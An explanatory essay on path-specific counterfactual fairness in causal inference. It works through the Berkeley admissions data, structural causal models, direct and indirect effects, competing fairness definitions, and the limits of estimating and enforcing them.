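# Path-specific counterfactual fairness, and discrimination that lies off the path from protected attribute to outcome

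## Why is discrimination treated as a question of cause and effect?

Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a test for discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and university admission. Protected attributes are traits, such as sex or race, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. A decision fails the test if changing the person's protected attribute would have changed the decision through certain unfair routes of influence. A rival view locates discrimination in a single faulty step in the decision process, and that step need not lie on any route from the attribute to the decision. Both views define discrimination in terms of causes, and a set of admissions figures from 1973 is the usual example of why this is necessary.

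For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate departments. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if sex and admission had been unrelated, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Since each department makes its own admissions decisions, they looked for the departments responsible, but found few. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men, with a total shortfall of 64 men.

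The six largest departments drew over a third of all applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give their figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
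| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Across the six departments combined, men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher than women's. But women have the higher rate in four of the departments, and men lead only slightly in the other two, C and E. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), only the gap in department A is statistically significant, and it favours women. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

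It comes from where people applied. More than half of the men chose A or B, which let in nearly two thirds of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Freedman and colleagues recomputed the rates as if both sexes had spread their applications in the same way, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. (Nearly all of that lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, so it is not much to lean on.)

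Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole. They traced the campus-wide gap to "prior screening at earlier levels of the educational system". Women made up almost two thirds of applicants to English and 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and departments that required less mathematics tended to be harder to enter.

That may well be right, but the percentages do not establish it. In the paper, "bias" meant an association between sex and decision too strong to put down to chance, and "discrimination" meant a decision that sex influenced when it had no bearing on the applicant's qualifications. A table can establish an association, but influence is causal, and several causal explanations fit the same table.

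Suppose the women who applied to a mostly male department were better prepared than the men. Equal admission rates would then mean that the committee held women to a higher standard. The Berkeley data contain no measure of qualifications, so Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women in each field were equally qualified, an assumption they admitted was false if taken broadly. Or suppose the committees were fair but a department's reputation kept women away. Its admission figures would look fine because those women never applied. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly points out that even with unbiased committees, the outcome may be unfair because of whatever influenced the choice of department.

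### Berkeley as a causal model

To distinguish such explanations, researchers write down what determines each quantity in a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) uses the standard definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which also includes a probability distribution over the background factors to account for chance.

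Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, write the case as three equations. With A for the applicant's sex, D for the department and Y for the admission decision, they are:

- A = f₁(U₁)
- D = f₂(A, U₂)
- Y = f₃(A, D, U₃)

The U's are background factors. U₂ covers everything besides sex that affects where a person applies, such as tastes and schooling. U₃ covers everything besides sex and department that affects the decision, such as the quality of the application. Each equation is a local mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. The second equation describes how people choose a field, which depends a lot on families and schools. The third describes how committees handle applications.

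A causal graph is a drawing of the same equations without their details. Every variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, so the arrows here are A → D, A → Y and D → Y. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point forward. Two such paths lead from sex to admission: the direct one, A → Y, and the one through department, A → D → Y. Department is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between the attribute and the outcome. In these terms, the 1975 finding was that the direct path did not seem to disadvantage women and that the gap came through the mediator.

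That reading assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Bickel printed in 1977, using the applicant's state of residence as his example.

An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose a department admits 80% of resident men and 60% of resident women, and 40% of non-resident men and 20% of non-resident women. A woman's chance of admission is 20 points lower than a man's whether or not she is a resident. But if half of the male applicants and all of the female applicants are residents, both sexes are admitted at a rate of 60%, and the department's row in the table shows no difference between them.

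Bhadane and colleagues allowed for a hidden common cause of this kind and checked whether the six-department data could still prove a direct influence of sex on admission. The check works one department at a time:

1. Take the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and got in, and the same share for women. Keep the larger of the two.
2. Do likewise for those who applied there and did not get in.
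3. Add the two numbers. If the sum is above 1 for any department then, on the authors' assumptions, sex must have influenced admission directly.

In the Berkeley data, the largest sum is about 0.32, for department C. The authors call fairness "undecidable" from these data because models with and without a direct influence both fit them. The check is also weak, because it can't detect anything unless a department attracts more than half of all applicants of one sex, and none of the six does.

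### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. If the university sent every applicant to the English department, "D = English" would replace the second equation, and the first and third would stay the same. This is different from looking at the people who chose to apply to English, because whatever led them to choose it may also affect their chances of admission.

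Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. At Berkeley, for instance, it would mean that committees could stop looking at applicants' sex without changing how people choose departments.

A counterfactual question is about a particular person, such as whether a woman rejected by a university would have been admitted had she been a man. We can answer it with a fully specified model in three steps: infer what we can about her background factors from what actually happened, change the protected attribute, and recompute everything it affects.

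A simplified version of the Berkeley case illustrates the steps. There are two departments, engineering and English. Each applicant has an inclination towards mathematics (U₂) and a quality of application (U₃), which are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100. Schools steer girls away from mathematics, so women apply to engineering only if their inclination is at least 80, while men apply if theirs is at least 40. Everyone else applies to English. Without considering sex, engineering admits applicants whose application quality is at least 50, and English, which has fewer places, admits those with at least 70.

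Under these rules, engineering admits half of each sex and English admits 30% of each, but together they admit 42% of men and 34% of women, close to the real campus totals.

Now take a woman who applied to English and did not get in.

1. Infer her background. Her inclination must be below 80, or she would have chosen engineering. The quality of her application must be below 70, or English would have taken her.
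2. Change her sex to male, and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute. With an inclination somewhere between 0 and 80, there is a one in two chance that it is at least 40, and in that case the man applies to engineering. With a quality somewhere between 0 and 70, there is a two in seven chance that it reaches the 50 that engineering requires. If he applies to English after all, he fails again. His chance of admission is therefore 1/2 × 2/7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

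Skipping the first step gives 42%, the figure for an average man. This applicant is not average, and the counterfactual has to take her rejection into account as evidence about her application.

If we change her sex only where the committee would see it and leave her application with English, she is still rejected. The whole 14% therefore comes through the choice of department, and whether it makes her rejection unfair depends on whether that path is unfair. Anyone who applies path-specific counterfactual fairness has to make that judgement first, because the equations do not supply it. *Fair Enough?* (2023) likewise says of the real Berkeley case that knowing the causal structure does not settle the question of discrimination.

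### Two places to look

The two paths correspond roughly to the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people less favourably because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Zhang and Bareinboim translate this distinction into graphs, where direct discrimination runs along the arrow from the attribute to the outcome and indirect discrimination runs along the other paths that connect them.

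On this view, discrimination lies in the protected attribute's effect on the outcome. To find it, one changes the person's attribute, keeps the equations the same, and sees how the decision changes through the unfair paths.

The other answer is that the discrimination is in one step of the process, an equation that responds to one of its inputs in a way that nobody can justify. To find it, one changes the equation and keeps the person's attributes the same. In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier work on causal fairness asks what would happen if certain variables had taken different values, while they ask what would happen if certain local mechanisms had behaved differently. They call any arrow or stretch of the process that is at fault an "objectionable component", and it need not begin at the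 protected attribute or end at the final decision. Their examples include discrimination based on height, accent and marital status.

In the toy model, the two answers agree about the schools. Steering girls away from mathematics is a faulty step, and it is also the first link of the path from sex through department to admission. The answers can differ on the English department. Suppose the university kept English short of places because it looked down on a subject it associated with women. Because of that faulty step, a man with an application of quality 60 would miss a place in English that he would have had under engineering's standard. But changing his sex in the model would not change the outcome, because a woman with his inclination would also have applied to English.

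## How does path-specific counterfactual fairness define an unfair decision?

In the simplified Berkeley model, changing a woman's sex only where the committee would see it meant treating her as a man in one equation and as a woman in another. Pearl precisely defined such mixtures in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), and path-specific counterfactual fairness is based on them.

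### One person with two values of the attribute

Imagine an employer that gives each job applicant a score, Y. A is the applicant's sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men, and M is years of relevant experience:

- M = A + U_M
- Y = 2A + 3M + U_Y

The first equation gives men one more year of experience than otherwise similar women, perhaps because women lose a year of work when they have children. The second gives men two extra points outright and everyone three points per year of experience. The U's again stand for everything else, such as when a person started work or how the interview went.

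Take a woman for whom U_M = 4 and U_Y = 1. She has four years of experience, and her score is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. We can now change her sex in three ways:

- In both equations, which gives her five years of experience and a score of 2 + 15 + 1 = 18.
- Only in the equation for the score, which leaves her with four years of experience and a score of 2 + 12 + 1 = 15.
- Only in the equation for experience, which gives her five years but no extra points for being a man, and so a score of 15 + 1 = 16.

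The notation for all of these is Y(a, M(a′)). It stands for the score she would get if her sex were a in the equation for the score, and her experience were whatever it would have been if her sex were a′. This is a nested counterfactual, because it has one counterfactual inside another. Pearl used it to define two effects, here worked out for this applicant:

- Natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 15 − 13 = 2
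- Natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 16 − 13 = 3

These effects are "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had by itself. An older measure, the controlled direct effect, fixes the mediator at a value the analyst picks. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, since without it he takes no aspirin. But if we fix his aspirin at some dose, the drug has a controlled direct effect.

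Indirect effects have no controlled version. We can shut off the path through experience by holding experience constant, but we can't shut off the direct arrow this way because it has no variable on it. Pearl's solution was to change the inputs to each equation instead of fixing variables.

The natural direct effect also matches a 1996 US appeals court ruling, which Pearl took as his guide. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For this applicant, everything else includes her four years of experience, so we compare 13 with 15.

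In this model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, 2 + 3 = 5, only because the equations are linear. Suppose the employer hires everyone who scores at least 17. The woman scores 13 and is rejected. Treating her as a man on just one path raises her score to 15 or 16, which is still too low. Treating her as a man on both raises it to 18, and she is hired. A man with the same background factors scores 18 and is hired, but treating him as a woman on just one path lowers his score to 16 or 15, and he is rejected. For yes-or-no decisions, the size of a path's effect can therefore depend on whose case we start from.

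### From every path to the unfair ones

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, did not distinguish between paths in their main definition. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had her protected attribute been different, with everything that the attribute influences changing too. To allow for chance, they compare probabilities:

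P(Y with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Y is the decision or prediction, and X is the person's other recorded characteristics. The equality must hold for every result y and every alternative value a′.

The applicant's score fails this test because it would have been 18 instead of 13 had the applicant been a man. Dropping the two points for men would not be enough, because a man would still have had the extra year of experience and scored 16. A rule will always pass if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. In this model, these are U_M and U_Y, so the employer could reward an early start in working life but not experience itself.

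Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone is unfair under this definition, even though the insurer never looks at race, because a driver might have chosen a different colour and paid a different price had their race been different. In a linear model, a price fitted to both race and colour is fair, because the two together show how aggressive the driver is, and the price then depends only on that.

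Counting every path is too strict if some of them are acceptable. This objection led Chiappa and Gillam (2018) to define path-specific counterfactual fairness in their paper *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Kusner and colleagues had already sketched their own version in a supplement. They hold every variable that is not on an unfair path at its actual value, change the attribute, and recompute the rest. If only the direct path is unfair, the applicant keeps her four years of experience and the comparison is again between 13 and 15.

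In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) defined discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute on the outcome along "disallowed" causal pathways. They average this effect over the population and require the average to stay between two limits. In the most relevant case, these limits remove the effect altogether.

However, the average direct effect of sex can be zero even when sex directly affects every applicant's score. Suppose the employer replaced the two points for men with a rule that gives two points to men under 40 and takes two points from men over 40, and that half of the applicants are in each age group. Changing sex from female to male on the direct path would raise the score of every applicant under 40 by two points and lower the score of every applicant over 40 by two points, so the average effect would be zero. Kusner and colleagues warn against average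 measures for this reason.

Chiappa and Gillam define a decision as fair towards an individual if it would have been the same if her protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Chiappa (2019), in a revised paper with the same title, treats one value of the attribute as a baseline and compares people who have the other value with that baseline. At Berkeley, for instance, a woman should get the same admissions decision she would have got if she had been a man along the unfair path only.

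This takes more care when fair and unfair paths share a variable. Suppose the employer also gives a point for each professional certificate, L, so that the equations become:

- M = A + U_M
- L = A + M + U_L
- Y = 2A + 3M + L + U_Y

Each year of experience brings one more certificate, and men also tend to take one more than women with the same experience. Suppose we judge this difference fair, because it is a matter of choice, but judge the two points for men and the lost year of experience unfair. With U_L = 0, the same woman has four years of experience, four certificates and a score of 12 + 4 + 1 = 17.

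To apply the definition, we change her sex in the equations for experience and the score, but not in the equation for certificates. She then has five years of experience and five certificates, the number a woman with five years would have. Her score is 2 + 15 + 5 + 1 = 23, so the unfair effect is six points. Changing her sex in the certificates equation too would give 24, and that additional point is the fair part of the effect.

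The method in Kusner and colleagues' supplement would give 24 here, because certificates lie on one of the unfair paths and so are allowed to change completely. Chiappa's version can separate the two influences on certificates by treating the arrow from experience to certificates as unfair only because it passes on the consequences of the lost year.

### The general form, and labels on variables

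Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, brought most of these definitions into one formula. It needs a set of paths, π, and a set of facts about the person or group, o. The path-specific counterfactual effect of changing the attribute from a₀ to a₁ is:

P(y with A = a₁ along π and a₀ elsewhere | o) − P(y with A = a₀ everywhere | o)

A decision is fair if this is zero, or, in a looser version, if its size is at most some tolerance τ. Different choices of π and o give different definitions:

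| Definition | Known about the person | Paths that count |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Nothing | All |
| Direct discrimination | Nothing, or the protected attribute | A → Y only |
| Indirect discrimination | Nothing, or the protected attribute | Those through attributes with no legal justification |
| Counterfactual fairness | All recorded attributes | All |
| Individual indirect discrimination | All recorded attributes | Those through attributes with no legal justification |

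According to Wu and colleagues, nobody had studied the combination in the last row before.

The known facts can include the decision itself, as they did with the woman's rejection in the simplified Berkeley model. Kusner and colleagues leave the decision out because they want to build new predictors, which have not made any decisions yet. That reason does not apply to a complaint about a past decision.

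Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of paths, because they consider it tedious to judge every path separately. They use two labels:

- A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some causal path leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable.
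- A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that, in our view, should not affect the decision, such as a name that reveals a person's sex. A decision shows "proxy discrimination" if setting the proxy to a different value would change the probabilities of the possible decisions.

The labels come with opposite assumptions about unlabelled paths. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's view, every path from the attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy. If we label nothing in the first version of the hiring model, the sceptic objects to the full five points and the benevolent observer to none.

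For educational testing, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) treats a test-taker's ability as a resolving variable. Group differences in answers are then acceptable if they come through ability, but a question is unfair if group membership affects the answer directly.

But labelling a whole variable is cruder than labelling paths. If certificates are a resolving variable, every path through them counts as fair, including the one that starts with the lost year of experience. The certificate the woman missed because of the lost year then no longer counts towards the unfair effect in the example, which falls from six points to five.

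### The labels are a moral judgement

The verdict depends on which paths we label unfair. For the original applicant, who scored 13, the possibilities are:

| Paths judged unfair | Score with her sex changed on those paths | Unfair loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 |
| Direct path | 15 | 2 |
| Path through experience | 16 | 3 |
| Both | 18 | 5 |

If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 16, whether she has a complaint about losing the job also depends on which paths are judged unfair. If only the direct path is unfair, her score would be 15 and she would still be rejected, but if the path through experience is unfair, she would be hired.

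The equations are the same in every row, and choosing between the rows is a moral decision about whether an employer may reward experience that women lose by having children. One could reasonably argue that the employer may, because experience makes people better at the job and the employer did not cause the gap. Nabi and Shpitser take the other side in a similar case, arguing that the number of an applicant's children should not influence hiring because having children should not harm women's careers.

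Whether a path is fair can also depend on the job. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be a fair requirement for construction work but not for accounting. In both cases the path runs from sex through the test result to the hiring decision.

The Berkeley admissions case shows that people can disagree about whether a path is unfair even when they have the same data and causal graph. Chiappa says that the effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair as far as the university is concerned. Kusner and colleagues also accepted this effect in their 2017 supplement, on the ground that applicants choose their departments freely, whatever their cultural background. A year later, in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, the same four authors allowed that it could be unfair, since applicants do not choose the society they are born into.

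More recent work also depends on a normative choice about which paths are fair. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used path-specific effects to audit language models that score résumés. They counted education and work experience as "business necessity" and names and addresses as "redlining", a term for using such details as stand-ins for a protected attribute. They stress that this division is normative and may differ between countries and industries. *Causal Humility* (2026) makes a similar point about a widely used income dataset, in which the moral meaning of education, occupation and marital status can depend on one's account of society.

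### Why the paths start at the protected attribute

People can label the causal paths that begin at the protected attribute and end at the decision however they like, but they can't label any other paths. Wu and colleagues' formula restricts π to these paths, and the path-specific definitions of Kusner, Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa have the same restriction.

Proxy discrimination also involves a path that starts at the protected attribute. Although we change the proxy and leave the attribute alone, a variable can only be a proxy if the attribute influences it. An exception is the causal version of statistical parity that Plečko and Bareinboim proposed, as *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) sets it out. It also requires the spurious effect to be zero. This effect is the part of a group disparity that comes from causes shared by the attribute and the outcome,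 so it doesn't follow a causal path from the attribute and isn't a path-specific effect.

There is good reason to start at the protected attribute. Suppose an employer arbitrarily gives five points to everyone from one town, and that men and women are equally likely to come from there. A woman from elsewhere who misses out on a job has been treated arbitrarily, but not because she is a woman. The definition captures this difference, since she would still be from elsewhere if she were a man. When a woman's score does fail the test, it is because she would have done better as a man, which is what people usually mean by sex discrimination.

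*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* gives a broader moral reason for thinking about fairness causally: people should not fare differently because of factors outside their control. It cites studies in which most participants favoured redistribution, depending on how much control people had over their outcomes. This reason applies to the effects of sex and race, but also to much besides protected attributes. One of the paper's examples is where a person was born, so the woman from the wrong town would have a complaint too. Explaining why the paths should start only at the protected attribute requires the narrower idea that discrimination wrongs people as members of a group.

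The definition also allows a protected attribute to affect a decision through legitimate paths. A construction firm can keep its fitness test even if fewer women pass it, and an employer can keep rewarding experience if we judge that path fair. The original version of counterfactual fairness would require both to remove the influence of sex from these measures. Requiring equal hiring rates for men and women could force the construction firm to hire people who failed the test.

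Separating the paths can also reveal discrimination that a comparison of overall results would miss. Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In six of them, the direct and indirect effects were both statistically significant but had opposite signs, so they offset each other and the total effect was close to zero.

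## How is the criterion measured and enforced, and when does that fail?

In the hiring example we knew every equation, so we could calculate what the applicant would have scored. An auditor usually has only records of what happened, and none of them describes a woman who was counted as a man in one equation and as a woman in the others. Whether the records are enough to calculate a path-specific effect depends on the causal graph.

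### Calculating an effect from records

The simplest case has one mediator, M, and no hidden common causes. The average result of giving the attribute one value on the direct path and another on the path through M is then:

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σₘ P(y | a, m) × P(m | a′)

In words, we take the mediator values of people with attribute a′ and apply the outcome rates of people with attribute a. For Berkeley, this means applying the men's admission rates to the departments that women chose. The six-department figures give 30%, which is also the women's actual rate. On this calculation the average direct effect of sex on women is about zero, and the whole 14-point gap comes through the choice of department. (Women's lead in department A makes up for their small deficits in C and E.)

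If some other factor affects both department and admission, we have to do the calculation separately for each value of that factor and then average the results. We could deal with Kruskal's objection this way if we had records of each applicant's state of residence. Without those records, the effect is unidentifiable, meaning two causal models can fit the data equally well but imply different effects.

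We can sometimes calculate a path-specific effect despite a hidden common cause. Chiappa gives a general test for this, due to the computer scientist Ilya Shpitser. Variables belong to the same group if hidden common causes link them, directly or in a chain. The effect is unidentifiable if the attribute has two arrows into the same group, one on a path we want to measure and the other on a path we want to leave out. At Berkeley, a hidden cause of department and admission puts both variables in one group. Sex has an arrow to admission on the direct path and an arrow to department on the indirect path, so we can't separate the two effects. If the hidden cause instead linked two mediators that lay only on unfair paths, we could still calculate the unfair effect.

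### When a fair and an unfair path divide

A problem can arise even without hidden common causes. Suppose an employer rewards both experience and certificates, and experience helps people get certificates. We decide that rewarding experience is fair but rewarding the certificates that come from it is not. The paths sex → experience → score and sex → experience → certificates → score share their first step, but only the longer one is unfair.

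To measure the unfair effect on a woman, we need to know which certificates she would have if she had the experience she would have had as a man. We then combine those certificates with her actual experience. Records show how much experience women have and how much men have, but not how much a given woman would have had as a man.

Wu and colleagues credit this result to a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. A variable in the position of experience is called a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take one value on one path and a different value on the other.

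An invented example shows how much this can matter. Say that 40% of women and 60% of men have long experience. Of people with long experience, 90% have a certificate, compared with 10% of everyone else. The employer hires only people who have both, which comes to 36% of women. At least two accounts fit these facts:

- Every woman with long experience would also have had it as a man. Changing sex on the unfair path then makes no difference to who is hired.
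- Every woman with long experience would have had short experience as a man, and the other way round. Changing sex on the unfair path then leaves only 10% of the experienced women with a certificate, and the hiring rate falls from 36% to 4%.

The second account is far-fetched, but no set of records could rule it out. The hiring model avoided the problem by assuming that everyone would have exactly one more year of experience as a man than as a woman.

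### Bounds

When data cannot give a single answer, they may still give a range. Wu and colleagues calculate the narrowest possible range for variables with a limited number of values:

1. List the ways in which each variable could respond to its direct causes. If a yes-or-no variable has one yes-or-no cause, there are only four: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. Whatever the hidden factors are, each person must fit one of these.
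2. Treat the share of people with each combination of responses as unknown, and require the shares to reproduce the recorded data.
3. Among all the shares that do so, find those that make the unfair effect as small and as large as possible.

The method was tested on simulated data, where the true effect was known. In a case with a dividing path but no hidden common causes, it gave a range of 0.177 to 0.184, and the true effect was 0.179. An older method had given −0.26 to 0.27. But when the simulation included a hidden common cause and the effect was estimated for people with particular characteristics, the ranges were far too wide to be useful. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55 when the true effect was 0.15.

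They also used Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Here they counted every path from sex to income and tolerated effects of up to 0.1. Of eight groups defined by age, education and marital status, four were clearly above the limit, one was within it, and the other three could have been above or within it.

Individual cases are especially hard to judge. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) studied treatments such as cancer drugs, which may help a patient directly but harm them through side effects. Even a randomised trial cannot show exactly what share of patients is harmed along each path, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment. In one of their examples, each path harms half of the population, but everyone harmed along one path gains as much along the other, so nobody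 is worse off overall.

The same kind of reasoning applies to Berkeley's Department C, which admitted 37% of men and 34% of women. Even if there are no hidden common causes, anywhere from 3% to 37% of its female applicants could be women who were rejected but would have got in if the committee had seen them as men. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that a department treated each woman fairly.

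### Limiting the effect or correcting the data

There are two main ways to build a predictor that meets the criterion. In the first, Nabi and Shpitser limit the average unfair effect while training a model to fit the data. The model cannot use a new person's own value for any variable that an unfair path affects, because that value carries the unfair influence. Instead, it averages over the variable's possible values. If the path through experience is unfair, an applicant with four years of experience and one with fourteen get the same prediction, other things being equal.

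This throws away a lot of legitimate information. Chiappa reports that the method reduced accuracy on the Adult data from 82% to 72%, no better than a classifier that ignores the data.

Chiappa proposed correcting the affected variables instead of averaging over them. The method infers a person's background factors from her record and recalculates the variables that the unfair paths affect, so the woman in the certificates example would be judged on her counterfactual score of 23 instead of her actual 17. Her four years of experience would count as five, and another woman's fourteen as fifteen, so differences between individual women remain.

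The correction is accurate only if the model's equations are. If women lose two years of experience because of their sex and the model assumes one, every woman is still a year short after the correction. The missed year ends up in her inferred background factors, as if it were unrelated to her sex. To reduce this problem, Chiappa used neural networks, which can fit complicated equations, and penalised them during training if the inferred background factors differed between men and women. This works only if the true background factors have the same distribution in both groups.

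The 2018 experiments used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Effects of sex removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, with added bias against women | 4,526 | Direct | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Adult | 48,842 | Direct, and through marital status | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Direct, and through bank accounts, savings and housing | 76.0% | 76.0% |

For Berkeley, a prediction based on department alone was right 67.9% of the time, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from removing the added bias. The Adult result depended on when training stopped. The table gives the figures after 15,000 steps, but by 20,000 steps the corrected accuracy had fallen to 74%.

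These accuracy figures are hard to interpret. They measure agreement with past outcomes that we have assumed to be partly unfair, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. A small loss also does not show that the corrected predictions are fair, because the datasets do not record what would have happened to the same people if their sex had been different.

The more recent *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* deals with attributes such as age, which have too many values to compare in pairs. It measures how strongly a prediction responds to a small change in the attribute along each path. A fair predictor must not respond along unfair paths, and it must respond along fair paths as strongly as the real outcome does.

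Sometimes no predictor can do both. The paper proves that, when the direct path from the attribute is unfair, doing both requires a legitimate variable to have the same influence on the expected outcome for every value of the attribute. For example, if an extra year of experience adds three points for a younger applicant and five for an older one, a predictor that ignores age cannot reproduce both values.

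The paper's simulations, with 500 datasets for each setting, also show why the second requirement matters. In a linear model, strongly limiting only the direct effect removed the protected attribute's weight of −1, but it also lowered the weights of two correlated variables by about 0.5 each, because the predictor used them to make up for the lost information. Adding a penalty for such changes made them smaller. But when the true outcome depended on the product of the three variables, improving the predictor on one requirement made it worse on the other.

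### When the fair policy is a lottery

Even a predictor that meets the criterion may lead to bad decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the test score both directly and through academic preparation. In this example, the effect through preparation counts as fair, but the effect that bypasses preparation counts as unfair because it may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test.

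The criterion requires that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics W, the admission rate would stay the same if their race were changed along the unfair path. If W is everything the college sees, the college can satisfy this only by giving all applicants the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

The proof is short:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. We don't know what she would have scored if her race had been different along the unfair path, and any score is possible.
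2. Fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people in the other group whose scores she might have had.
3. An average can equal the highest chance only if everyone included in it has that chance, so everyone in the other group does.
4. By the same requirement, everybody in her own group must have the same chance as the people in the other group.

The general theorem assumes a finite number of possible applicant profiles, all of which occur. Let Z be a part or summary of the profile that satisfies two conditions:

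- Changing the protected attribute along the unfair paths never changes Z.
- For every applicant, each profile in another group with the same Z has some chance of being the profile she would have had in that group.

Any policy that is fair with W equal to the whole profile can then depend only on Z. In the college example, no variable in the profile can serve as Z. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could select students by age but not by test score.

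Another theorem concerns what decision-makers want. Suppose they all value both graduation and diversity but disagree about how much diversity matters. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if all of them would prefer some other policy that admits no more students than the college has room for. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is true of every path-specifically fair policy for almost every possible population, under these conditions:

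- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how to rank applicants within each group.
- Each group can contain applicants who are worth admitting.
- W has a finite number of values, and at least two of them can occur in every group.
- The value of admitting people, in fact and in the counterfactual cases, is spread continuously and does not bunch at particular levels.

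"Almost every" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but are a negligible part of all the possibilities. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping the fairness requirement.

These results are serious, but a defender can reply that the lottery disappears if the unfair path changes everyone's score by the same amount, as Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge. If the path lowers each disadvantaged applicant's score by 50 points, the college can set the threshold for those applicants 50 points lower. The linear hiring model and Chiappa's correction of it both work this way. But Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, which seems right for test scores.

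The lottery also depends on the college being unable to observe preparation itself. If it could, preparation would satisfy the conditions for Z, because the unfair path does not run through it, and the college could admit the best-prepared applicants. The theorem rules out using a score that mixes preparation with unfair influence when the college cannot separate the two.

The lottery theorem does not apply to weaker versions of the criterion, in which W is less than the whole profile. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that policies are typically still dominated in that case, but their theorem on dominance, as stated, requires W to distinguish at least two kinds of applicant. It therefore doesn't cover a rule like Nabi and Shpitser's, which limits only the average effect over the whole population.

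Finally, a defender could reject the way the theorem compares policies. The theorem's decision-makers care only about who graduates and how diverse the class is, whereas path-specific fairness concerns what a college owes each applicant. On this view, an applicant has a right not to lose her place for an unfair reason, even if respecting that right means fewer graduates. But this reply is much less convincing when the fair policy also gives fewer places to the group it is supposed to protect.

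### How much depends on the graph

All these methods start from a causal graph, and people rarely know the true one. Causal discovery algorithms can generate possible graphs from patterns of dependence in data, but these graphs vary.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tried four causal discovery algorithms on the records of 299 heart-failure patients and compared the results with a graph they had drawn up with a medical expert. The most successful algorithm found 10 of the 27 links in that graph.

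They then estimated the effects of gender on death under the expert's graph and under the graph from one of the algorithms, FCI. The direct effect changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These changes of sign mean little, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%. The graphs also classified the other variables differently, which is more informative. Only ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was a mediator in both. Every other mediator in the expert's graph became a source of spurious effects under FCI, so its influence no longer counted as an effect of gender. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard, since it relies on one specialist and contains loops, which these methods do not allow.

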